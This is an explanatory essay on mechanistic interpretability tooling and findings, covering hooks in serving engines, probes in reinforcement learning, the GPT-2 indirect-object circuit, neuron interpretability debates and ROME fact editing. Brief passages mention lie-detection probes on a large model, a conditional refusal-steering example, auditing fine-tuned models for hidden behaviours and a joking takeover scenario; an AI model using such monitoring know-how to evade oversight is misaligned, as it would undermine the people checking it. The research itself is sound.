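nnterp is Dumas's attempt to have uniform names and exact behaviour together. It is a thin layer over NNsight that renames the parts of more than 50 model variants to a common scheme, so that `model.layers_output[5]` means the same thing in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, and always gives a tensor. It also runs tests whenever someone loads a model, checking that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention scores add up to 1, and that a change to an activation affects the result. These tests caught the 4.54 problem on the day of release. Dumas calls them sanity checks and does not claim that they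 guarantee correctness. Access to attention scores remains fragile, because it depends on the name of a variable inside Hugging Face's code, and it requires a slower version of attention.

TransformerLens has since dropped its original design, which reimplemented models. According to its version 3 guide, any difference between the reimplementation and Hugging Face's version was a latent source of bugs. The new class, TransformerBridge, wraps the Hugging Face model in an adapter that supplies the old uniform names. It leaves the weights unprocessed unless the researcher asks otherwise. It supports more than 9,000 models in over 50 families, according to the project's README. The old class still works, but the developers plan to remove it in the next major version.

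So both libraries now wrap the original code, and the argument between the two designs is largely over. Developers now write adapters instead of rewriting models, which takes much less manual work. But version 3 also drops the old setting for loading a model onto several processors, which is a serious omission for anyone who trains large models. According to the version 3 guide, the developers are still working out the right replacement.

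Other libraries have different drawbacks. With pyvene, a researcher describes an intervention in a configuration, which is easy to share and combine with others but less direct than writing ordinary Python at the point of change. TDHook (Poupart, 2025) accepts any PyTorch model, including ones with several inputs and outputs, and comes with more than 25 ready-made methods. Because it is so general, it has no uniform names for the parts of a transformer. TDHook looks the most complete of the seven libraries in Poupart's comparison table, but he says he chose the features to highlight its strengths. Penzai provides tools for inspecting and rebuilding networks in JAX, so it doesn't work with the many models and tools that exist only for PyTorch.

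For small experiments, the choice of interpretability library makes little difference to speed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B with four libraries, and all took about a third of a second for 32 examples. The old TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model because it had to convert the weights, while the others took 4 to 6. The large differences in speed are between any of these libraries and the software that companies use.

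### Why fast software skips the hook

Companies serve models to customers with a serving engine, which is software that runs a trained model for many people at once. The best-known open-source engine is vLLM. Laboratories also use these engines during reinforcement learning, when the model has to write many answers for scoring.

A graphics processor (GPU) runs small programs called kernels, such as one that multiplies two matrices. In PyTorch's default eager mode, the main processor (CPU) launches each kernel separately. A hook is a Python function that the CPU runs between two launches. Each launch takes time, and generating a single token requires many short kernels.

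Engines avoid the delay with CUDA graphs. *CoRun* (2026) describes how an engine records the whole sequence of kernels once, then replays it with a single command. A replay needs the same tensor sizes and memory addresses as the recording, so an engine with 31 tokens to process may use a recording made for 32 and fill the last place with padding. During a replay, the CPU doesn't run the Python code between kernels, so it never calls the hook.

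The obvious solution is to switch CUDA graphs off, but that slows the model down. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that CUDA graphs made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generate text 1.26 times as fast on an H100, a GPU common in data centres, saving about 3 milliseconds per token. A company with a similar setup would lose that time on every token, in addition to the time the hook takes to run.

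Attention causes a different problem because standard attention computes a score for every pair of tokens. For a text of 16,384 tokens, each head computes 268 million scores. In a model with 32 heads per layer, storing them at two bytes each would take about 17 gigabytes per layer.

FlashAttention, which is now the default in vLLM, avoids storing the attention scores. It merges the whole computation into one kernel that works through the earlier tokens in blocks, using the small, fast memory on the chip. The raw scores have to become shares that add up to 1, but the final total is not available until the last block. So the kernel keeps a running total, adds each block's contribution to the output, corrects the earlier contributions as the total grows, and discards the scores. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) emphasise in *OrigaMI* that the kernel never holds the final attention scores,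 which means a hook cannot copy them.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when compilers merge neighbouring operations into one kernel, because the values between them never reach the GPU's main memory. Engines also arrange the remaining values to suit these merged kernels. *VERS* (2026), which steers a small Qwen model inside vLLM, found that the engine stores the residual stream as two separate tensors, so the steering hook has to edit their sum. Someone who read only one of the tensors would get a vector of the right length that was not the residual stream.

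Batching adds some bookkeeping. An engine combines tokens from many users' requests into one tensor, and the mixture changes at every step. A researcher who wants to steer one conversation has to find which rows belong to it at each step, or the change will affect other users' conversations.

### Models that do not fit on one GPU

Large models need several GPUs. Engineers can put different layers on different GPUs, or split individual layers so that each GPU holds a slice of every matrix. If they split layers, a hook may receive only part of an activation. During training, the software often discards activations to save memory and recomputes them when it needs gradients, which makes a hook run twice for the same input.

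These difficulties have probably influenced which models researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest model in each. Among those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, even though much stronger open models were already available. The typical open model released in 2024 was about ten times the size of the typical model studied. Cost must explain some of this, because most universities cannot afford the GPUs, but researchers who have them must still design experiments around how the model is split across them.

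*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) shows that good engineering can remove much of the difficulty. The paper uses the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into token scores to see what the model would predict at that point. Earlier code ran the model again for every layer. The new system saves the activations as the model generates text and converts them all at the end. On Llama-3.1-8B, divided among four GPUs, it produced 25 tokens a second, compared with 0.6 for the older method. This 41-fold speedup reflects the older method's inefficiency as much as the new system's quality.

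They also work out how much memory this takes. For 1,500 tokens in a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, the outputs of all the layers come to

$$1500 \times 8192 \times 80 \approx 9.8 \times 10^{8}$$

numbers, or about 2 gigabytes. That is manageable for one text. A laboratory that wanted to keep the same record for thousands of conversations at once would need a very good reason.

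### Getting inside a serving engine

Many researchers avoid the problem by working in two steps. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of when models decide to use a tool, generated text quickly in vLLM and then ran the finished text through the model again with hooks attached. This works because the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a single pass over the whole text recovers them all. But the model has to run twice, and the second run comes too late to steer what the model writes.

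Since 2025, several groups have tried to build the tools into the serving engine instead. IBM's vLLM Hook began when David Cox asked his colleagues, "Do your techniques work on vLLM?" *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that vLLM does not let users read or change its internal states, which rules out many published methods. PyTorch hooks run only in eager mode, so the current version of vLLM Hook builds the reading or steering step into the CUDA graph and saves activations to memory reserved in advance. Ko and colleagues still advise developers to use as few hooks as possible.

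The UK AI Security Institute's *vLLM-Lens* reads and steers the residual stream, and keeps track of batches and models split across GPUs. In a test that saved one layer's activations for every token, it was about 20 per cent slower than plain vLLM, but 8.1 times as fast as ordinary Hugging Face code and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The institute's team had tuned its tool on the cluster used for the comparison, and it expected an upcoming version of NNsight to be about as fast on a single GPU. Model size is no longer a barrier. On four machines, vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, and finished 371 test conversations in under four and a half minutes.

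OrigaMI goes further by making interpretability methods part of the engine. Developers specify which part of which layers to read or change, and under what condition. One example compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored direction for a certain kind of request and, if they are similar enough, adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. OrigaMI turns these instructions into kernels and records them in the CUDA graph with the rest of the model, so the GPU can run it all without waiting for the CPU.

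Blum and colleagues found that steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the time between tokens by 443 per cent with TransformerLens, 154 per cent with NNsight and 1.2 per cent with OrigaMI, compared with plain vLLM. They ran the research libraries in eager mode, and adding a vector to an activation takes very little computation, so the first two figures mostly reflect the slow software underneath.

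Their solution for attention scores is a modified kernel called FlashInspect. Researchers usually care only about large scores, so the kernel drops any token whose share of the attention is already below a chosen threshold. It can do this safely because the running total only grows, so a token's share can never rise. For example, if a token's share is 6 out of 8, or 0.75, after the first block, and the next block adds 4 to the total, the share falls to 6 out of 12, or 0.5. The kernel checks the remaining tokens once it has the final total. With a threshold of 0.05, no more than 20 tokens can remain at the end. On long texts, this reduced the number of tokens the engine processed per second by 5.2 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for computing the scores a second time.

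| Method inside the engine | Measured cost compared with plain vLLM |
|---|---|
| Steering one layer (OrigaMI) | 1.2% more time between tokens |
| Saving one layer's activations for every token (vLLM-Lens) | About 20% slower |
| Reading large attention scores (OrigaMI) | 4.9% more time between tokens |
| SAE on one layer (OrigaMI) | 2.6–9.1% more time between tokens |
| SAEs on five layers (OrigaMI) | 13.5–42.8% more time between tokens |

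Better software cannot remove the overhead shown in the last two rows. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, an SAE with 16 times as many features needs about 268 million weights for its encoding step alone, and the engine has to use them on every token. The weights also take up memory that could have gone to customers' requests. Blum and colleagues ran five SAEs on a 70-billion-parameter model and found that it could handle about 35 requests at once, compared with 50 when they switched the SAEs off and released the memory.

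These systems also bring back some of the manual work that TransformerLens was meant to remove. Developers have to place OrigaMI's hooks by hand for each new architecture, and the engine must still split a merged kernel to run a hook in the middle of it. vLLM-Lens covers only the residual stream. Even so, by late 2026 a builder could run a probe or a steering vector in a fast engine with little overhead. The objection that interpretability is too slow for real systems applies to older tools or large SAEs.

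### How hard is it to add a probe to reinforcement learning?

Serving engines only run models, while training software must also compute gradients and update weights. Most of the evidence that interpretability tools fit badly into training software is the opinion of people who know the laboratories' software. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda called it a "massive pain" to change that software so that training could use a model's internals.

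One reader could not see why. They suggested running a probe on the activations and adding its output to the reward that each answer earns in reinforcement learning. Training would treat that number like any other score, so nobody would have to compute gradients through the probe. (Whether it would be wise to train a model on its own internals is a separate dispute.)

Nanda conceded that this version would be "fairly annoying rather than very annoying", and described two ways to do it. The laboratory could apply the probe while the model writes, which means changing the software that generates the answers. Or it could run the finished answers through the model again and read the activations then. The second is easier to build, but it adds significant computation and might require setting up the model slightly differently. He still expected resistance, because training is delicate and a failed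 run is very expensive.

Another participant replied that the change would take "at most a few days" and, if done properly, would be unlikely to break anything else, because a probe uses so little memory and computation. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers does need only about 8,000 operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model. This participant thought that even retraining the probe regularly would not be so bad, but Nanda considered it a complex and non-standard step to add to the middle of a training run.

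Reward models, which laboratories have long used to score answers, are a partial precedent for using probes in training. Some consist of a language model with a linear layer on top, and that layer is in effect a probe on the final residual stream. But a reward model is usually a separate network that reads the finished text, while a probe has to read the model being trained, whose weights change at every update.

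The tools built for vLLM make the estimate of a few days look plausible for the simple version, at least in software that resembles vLLM. They help much less with the other methods on Nanda's list, such as adding a probe's score to the loss and computing gradients through it, because the probe then has to work inside the training software, across all the GPUs that hold the model. "Massive pain" may be a fair description of that. For a probe in the reward, a few days of an engineer's time costs little compared with a training run that costs millions of dollars, so a laboratory's decision would depend much more on what it expected to gain and how much it feared breaking the run.

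## Why is a circuit hard to turn into a design decision?

Even with fast enough software, a laboratory needs findings worth acting on. Circuits are the most detailed findings the field has, and one of the best known is in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how this model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In this task, called indirect object identification, the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The subject, "John", already appears twice in the sentence.

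### How GPT-2 small finds the name

The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, so for this sentence the measure is

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about $e^{3.56} \approx 35$ times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3 per cent of sentences, but that figure compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy on the task at 79.7 per cent, probably because it also counts as errors the sentences where a third word is most probable.

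A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. To find out whether GPT-2 small does something like this, Wang and colleagues started from the answer and worked backwards. Ordinary activation patching could not tell them whether a head affects the answer directly or only by way of another head. They therefore devised path patching:

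1. Run the model on a normal sentence.
2. Take one head's output from a second sentence, which is the same except that it has three unrelated names.
3. Insert that output only on the direct routes from the head to the part under study. These routes may pass through the residual stream and MLP layers, but not through other heads.
4. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

When Wang and colleagues studied the final answer, three heads near the end of the network stood out. On average, these heads gave 59 per cent of their attention to "Mary". They also copied whichever name they attended to, each succeeding on more than 95 per cent of samples in a copying test, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them name movers, then looked for the heads that direct their attention and the heads that feed into those. They sorted the 26 heads they found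 into seven groups.

| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Detect the repeat by another route, using what the previous token heads recorded |
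| S-inhibition heads | The last word | Pass this on to the name movers, which then attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | The last word | Attend to the remaining name and copy it into the answer |
| Negative name movers | The last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The last word | Copy the name if someone removes the ordinary name movers |

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position in the sentence. The researchers separated the two by using sentences in which one signal was correct and the other was reversed, and found that position mattered more. So the heads work largely by signalling where the name to avoid appears.

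The researchers were surprised to find backup heads. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over the copying. They identified the eight that contributed most, some of which had been doing rather different things before the removal.

### Is that the whole circuit?

Wang and colleagues set their circuit three tests. The first, faithfulness, asks whether the circuit performs as well as the full model. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit with everything else knocked out, then

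$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

That is 13 per cent of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out a lot. Suppose that a model contains two separate circuits, either of which could do the task alone. A researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score and miss half the mechanism. The second test, completeness, therefore removes the same heads $K$ from both the circuit and the full model, and checks that

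$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small. It did when the researchers chose the heads at random or removed a whole group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. Something in GPT-2 small can evidently do much of this task without the heads they identified.

The third test, minimality, checks whether every head is needed. Each head contributed at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference under some condition, so none was included by mistake, though several contributed very little.

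The researchers also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so it matched the full model more closely than the larger circuit did, but the completeness test revealed its omissions more easily. Someone choosing between them on faithfulness alone would pick the worse explanation.

All of this concerns attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLP layers in detail, but they found that the model could no longer do the task without them.

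### What could a builder change?

A builder has no setting that creates an S-inhibition head. The heads in a layer start out interchangeable, and different ones might well end up doing these jobs in another training run. The details also change between models in the same family. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly influence the answer, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

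The negative name movers push down the score of the right answer, so deleting them would probably raise the logit difference on this task. But the researchers suspect that these heads help the model hedge. In ordinary text the obvious name is sometimes wrong, and a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. Removing the heads could therefore improve the score on 15 templates while making the model slightly worse on other text.

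The paper connects the circuit to one training setting, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Wang and colleagues guess that backup heads arise from dropout. If they are right, training without it might produce circuits that have fewer backup heads and are easier to study. They did not test this, and a builder would still decide whether to use dropout based on the loss.

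The circuit was more useful for predicting a mistake. It relies on detecting which name is repeated, so the researchers added a sentence that repeated the other name too. In one example, John and Mary go to a store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives some milk to someone the model has to name. With these added sentences, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the mistakes. This is close to what Stephen Casper later asked for, a prediction about how a network will handle unusual inputs. A builder could respond by adding such sentences to the training data or the tests. However, Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. A builder who found the mistake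 in ordinary testing would add the same sentences.

### One prompt at a time

Wang and colleagues studied one task in one small model, and still left out some checks for lack of time. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which apply a similar idea to a much larger model and can be made for any prompt. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a more readable substitute built from features much like those of an SAE. For a given prompt, it calculates how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin", and the graph included features for Texas between the prompt and the answer.

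Such a graph shows a step that doesn't appear in the output, and nobody had to guess in advance that Texas would be involved. But Anthropic's researchers said they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also said the graphs capture a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand one, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

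Suppose a builder wants to know how a new data mixture has changed a model's reasoning on 1,000 test questions. At three hours each, the graphs would take one person 3,000 hours, more than a year and a half of work, and about 750 of them might explain little. Running the questions and counting the right answers takes minutes.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Setting the removed outputs to zero, the obvious method, can cause damage unrelated to the task. Suppose a head's output always lies between 9 and 11, and later layers have adapted to a value of about 10. A zero would then disrupt those layers because they never normally receive one. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used average outputs instead.

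They then took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because every sentence of the original kind repeats one name, and averaging over those would have preserved that clue. This was a sensible choice, but the 87 per cent figure depends on the kind of removal, the measure and the set of sentences used. A team that chose differently could report a different number for the same 26 heads.

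Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's criteria identify a single explanation. They trained small networks on simple true-or-false functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one met the criteria. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed causal tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

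Nobody can list every candidate explanation for a large language model, so this result may not carry over exactly, though it would be odd if explanations became unique as networks grew. Méloux and colleagues point to a stricter approach that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. An engineer might not care much whether an explanation is unique, as long as it correctly predicts what a change will do. But when two explanations fit all the existing tests and imply different changes, the engineer has to try both changes, as engineers already do.

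*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing mechanistic interpretability methods, supports attribution methods, which estimate how much each component matters without testing every one separately. It casts doubt on SAEs as a way to locate variables that a model is already known to use. These results can help a researcher choose a method, but a method that scores well at finding circuits may still find ones that are no use to someone building a model.

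### Can agents do the work?

If finding circuits mainly takes human labour, AI agents could reduce that labour, but it is still difficult to tell how good they are at the task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of the circuit for indirect object identification. The description names the main groups of heads, gives numbers for some of them, and calls these the "canonical heads" from published work. It credits that work to Anthropic, although Wang and most of the co-authors were at Redwood Research. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering John's score directly, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they act on the name movers' attention.

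The circuit has been public since 2022 and tutorials describe it, so an agent can give a mostly correct description from memory. A good score would not show that the agent could find a circuit nobody has described. A fair test would need an unpublished circuit whose correct description the examiners already know. That is hard to arrange because people take so long to find circuits and more than one answer may be correct.

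### Five concepts in two neurons

The MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in GPT-2's layers. For years, most researchers thought they could not interpret the neurons there one by one because of superposition, the supposed overlap of features.

Suppose that a network has two neurons and needs to represent five concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, spaced evenly like the points of a five-pointed star:

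| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Chess | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Jazz | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Taxes | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that concept's number for the neuron in the table and adds the results. A text about cats sets the neurons to (1, 0), so cats score 1, rain and taxes score 0.31, and chess and jazz score −0.81. If the layer ignores any score below 0.5, it detects only cats. The same cutoff works for a text about any one of the other concepts.

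A text about paying taxes in the rain causes an error. The directions for rain and taxes add up to (0.62, 0), which scores 0.62 for cats but only 0.19 each for rain and taxes, so the network detects a cat and misses both real topics. But if each concept appears independently in one text in 1,000, rain and taxes occur together in only one in a million. The network therefore represents five concepts with two neurons and is rarely wrong.

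A researcher who looks only at the first neuron will see it respond to cats, rain and taxes, and no sensible label will fit. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is only one explanation for polysemantic neurons. For example, a network with two concepts and two neurons could store cats as (0.71, 0.71) and rain as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would respond to both concepts, but the concepts would not overlap because their directions are at right angles.

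The case for SAEs came from superposition. If the real units are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, researchers have to train a second network to find them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of both superposition and single-meaning neurons in language models, but most of the field searched for directions, with mixed results. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion.

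### "Already clean"

Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish this view, argued on 15 October 2026 that it was mostly wrong. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can study a network's own neurons directly.

The most famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the example images hundreds of times before wondering what they might have in common, and now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision to the essay still describes the neuron as detecting cats and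 cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that he and Chris Olah first presented as superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would recover it from those neurons' combined activity. Cammarata has since found that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

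Retraining the model gave more important evidence. Cammarata and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer. Cammarata then added architectural improvements that others had designed to help deep layers learn, kept the size and the data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks mix concepts because they run out of neurons, since the small versions should then have mixed concepts the most.

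Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate of how many jobs neurons have in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The estimate treats a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as separate "poles", because the two can mean different things. About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes, during training, to detect things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Poor tools make the mixing look worse. One tool looked only at the preceding words, so a neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things until someone noticed that it often responded when the next word was "boat".

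### How large a change is it?

The 90 per cent measures something different from the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata's team at OpenAI had interpreted in GPT-2 XL in 2023, though press reports set the two figures side by side. In the earlier study, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a neuron counted as interpreted if the explanation captured more than half the variation in its activity. Only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons met that threshold. The new estimate is based on whether a neuron has one main job, with small offshoots allowed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, calls the essay a solid contribution but also notes that nobody has shown a like-for-like rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent.

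A better comparison uses the same model twice. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The weights had not changed since 2023, so the whole increase came from better tools and a different standard, though nobody knows how much each contributed.

Neel Nanda thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his view that the essay is interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the neurons it describes still look polysemantic. One can certainly stretch a description until it covers anything. Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as one thing, and advises readers not to rely on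 them too heavily.

We can settle this by testing whether descriptions make correct predictions. Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) did so on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents investigate neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the hardest test, it estimated a neuron's strong activations token by token, and these estimates repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

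These results are much stronger evidence than a label that sounds right. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because a description that says only "Colorado" is enough to separate a passage about Denver from a recipe. Tigges and colleagues also find that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

They also report that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. That rise is small if the goal is to understand the model, but it matters more to a builder. If loss falls with computation as in the *ArchSpace* formula, with $L_\infty = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, making up for the rise would take about 1.8 times as much computation, so builders have reason to keep the weak activations even if they are hard to describe.

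Goodfire sells interpretability, so it helps that researchers elsewhere have found something similar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out a neuron that adds one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others.

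The choice of texts could affect all these results. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants the same tests run on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. People most need an explanation when a model gets unfamiliar input, and a description that works on ordinary web pages might fail on such input. A description should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

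### What readable neurons would settle

If most neurons are readable, a builder could inspect a model without training an SAE for each layer or giving up memory to run it. The neurons are already in the model, and they keep their places during further training, so a builder could compare them before and after. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap did this with fine-tuned models, and the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

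If unreadable neurons are a symptom of an architecture that learns badly, the InceptionV1 result could help builders spot flaws in a design. But the improvements that made the last layer easier to read came from people who were trying to make networks learn better and didn't read any neurons to find them. Choosing an architecture for its readable neurons may also have a hidden drawback. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a change to the MLP layer that raised the share of neurons with a quick explanation from 35 to 60 per cent, but may have made some of the other features harder to find.

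A builder who could interpret every neuron in a model might still miss what the neurons do in combination. Nanda worries about this, according to Hindustan Times. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might play a part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with something that represents socks. The number of combinations is enormous, and labels for single neurons do not cover them. A researcher writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had already listed this among the field's problems, since people who can divide a large model into understandable pieces still have to use those pieces to understand the whole.

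Wang and colleagues could say what each of the seven groups of heads in their GPT-2 small circuit did, but a builder still didn't know which setting to change. The same could easily happen with neurons. Suppose a builder finds that the neurons for carrying digits in long additions are weak. More arithmetic examples, extra layers or a longer training run might strengthen them. To choose among these, the builder would have to train a few small models and compare their scores.

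## Do interpretability methods change models better than simpler methods do?

A builder who wants to change a trained model can write a better prompt, fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples), or improve the data. An interpretability method is worth adopting only if it gets a better result for the same effort. Researchers have compared interpretability methods with simpler ones on finished models, for tasks ranging from correcting a fact to spotting a harmful request. Using a model's internals during its main training raises other problems.

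### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) was the earliest well-known attempt. The Space Needle experiment uses the paper's method, causal tracing, which measures how much of the probability lost to the noise returns when the experimenter restores one activation.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later carries the result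 to the end of the prompt.

To test this, they tried to change a fact by rewriting one MLP layer, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). An MLP layer has two main weight matrices. The first produces a list of neuron activations, and the second, $W$, turns that list into the layer's output. ROME treats the activations as a key $k$ and the output $Wk$ as the value stored under it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

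1. Find the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle by averaging the neuron activations at the end of its name over 50 short random texts.
2. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that it remains a tower.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

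The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, which helps the edit avoid affecting common keys. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix.

For example, suppose that keys and values have two numbers each, and ignore $C$. The Space Needle's key is (0.6, 0.8), its present value is (1, 0), and the new value should be (0, 1). The edit then adds (−1, 1) to the output for this key. The output for a key at right angles to it, such as (0.8, −0.6), doesn't change. But for the similar key (0.8, 0.6), the edit adds (−0.96, 0.96), nearly the full change. If that key belongs to another landmark in Seattle, the edited model may place that landmark in Paris too.

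Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a dataset of false facts for testing whether an edited model states the new fact, whether it still does so when the prompt is rephrased, and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three tests, so a method can't score well if it fails any one of them.

| GPT-2 XL | New fact preferred | Also when rephrased | Similar subjects still right | Overall |
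|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

ROME clearly outperformed fine-tuning on a single fact, but human readers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from the model with limited fine-tuning. An edit also works in only one direction, so a model that now puts the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's iconic landmark. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and said it was not a practical method for large-scale training.

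### The layer that tracing finds is not the best one to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ROME, which successfully edits facts in layers found by causal tracing, is really a case of understanding leading to control. The paper used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, should work best for the facts with the strongest tracing effect there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and it was close to zero in most other layers.

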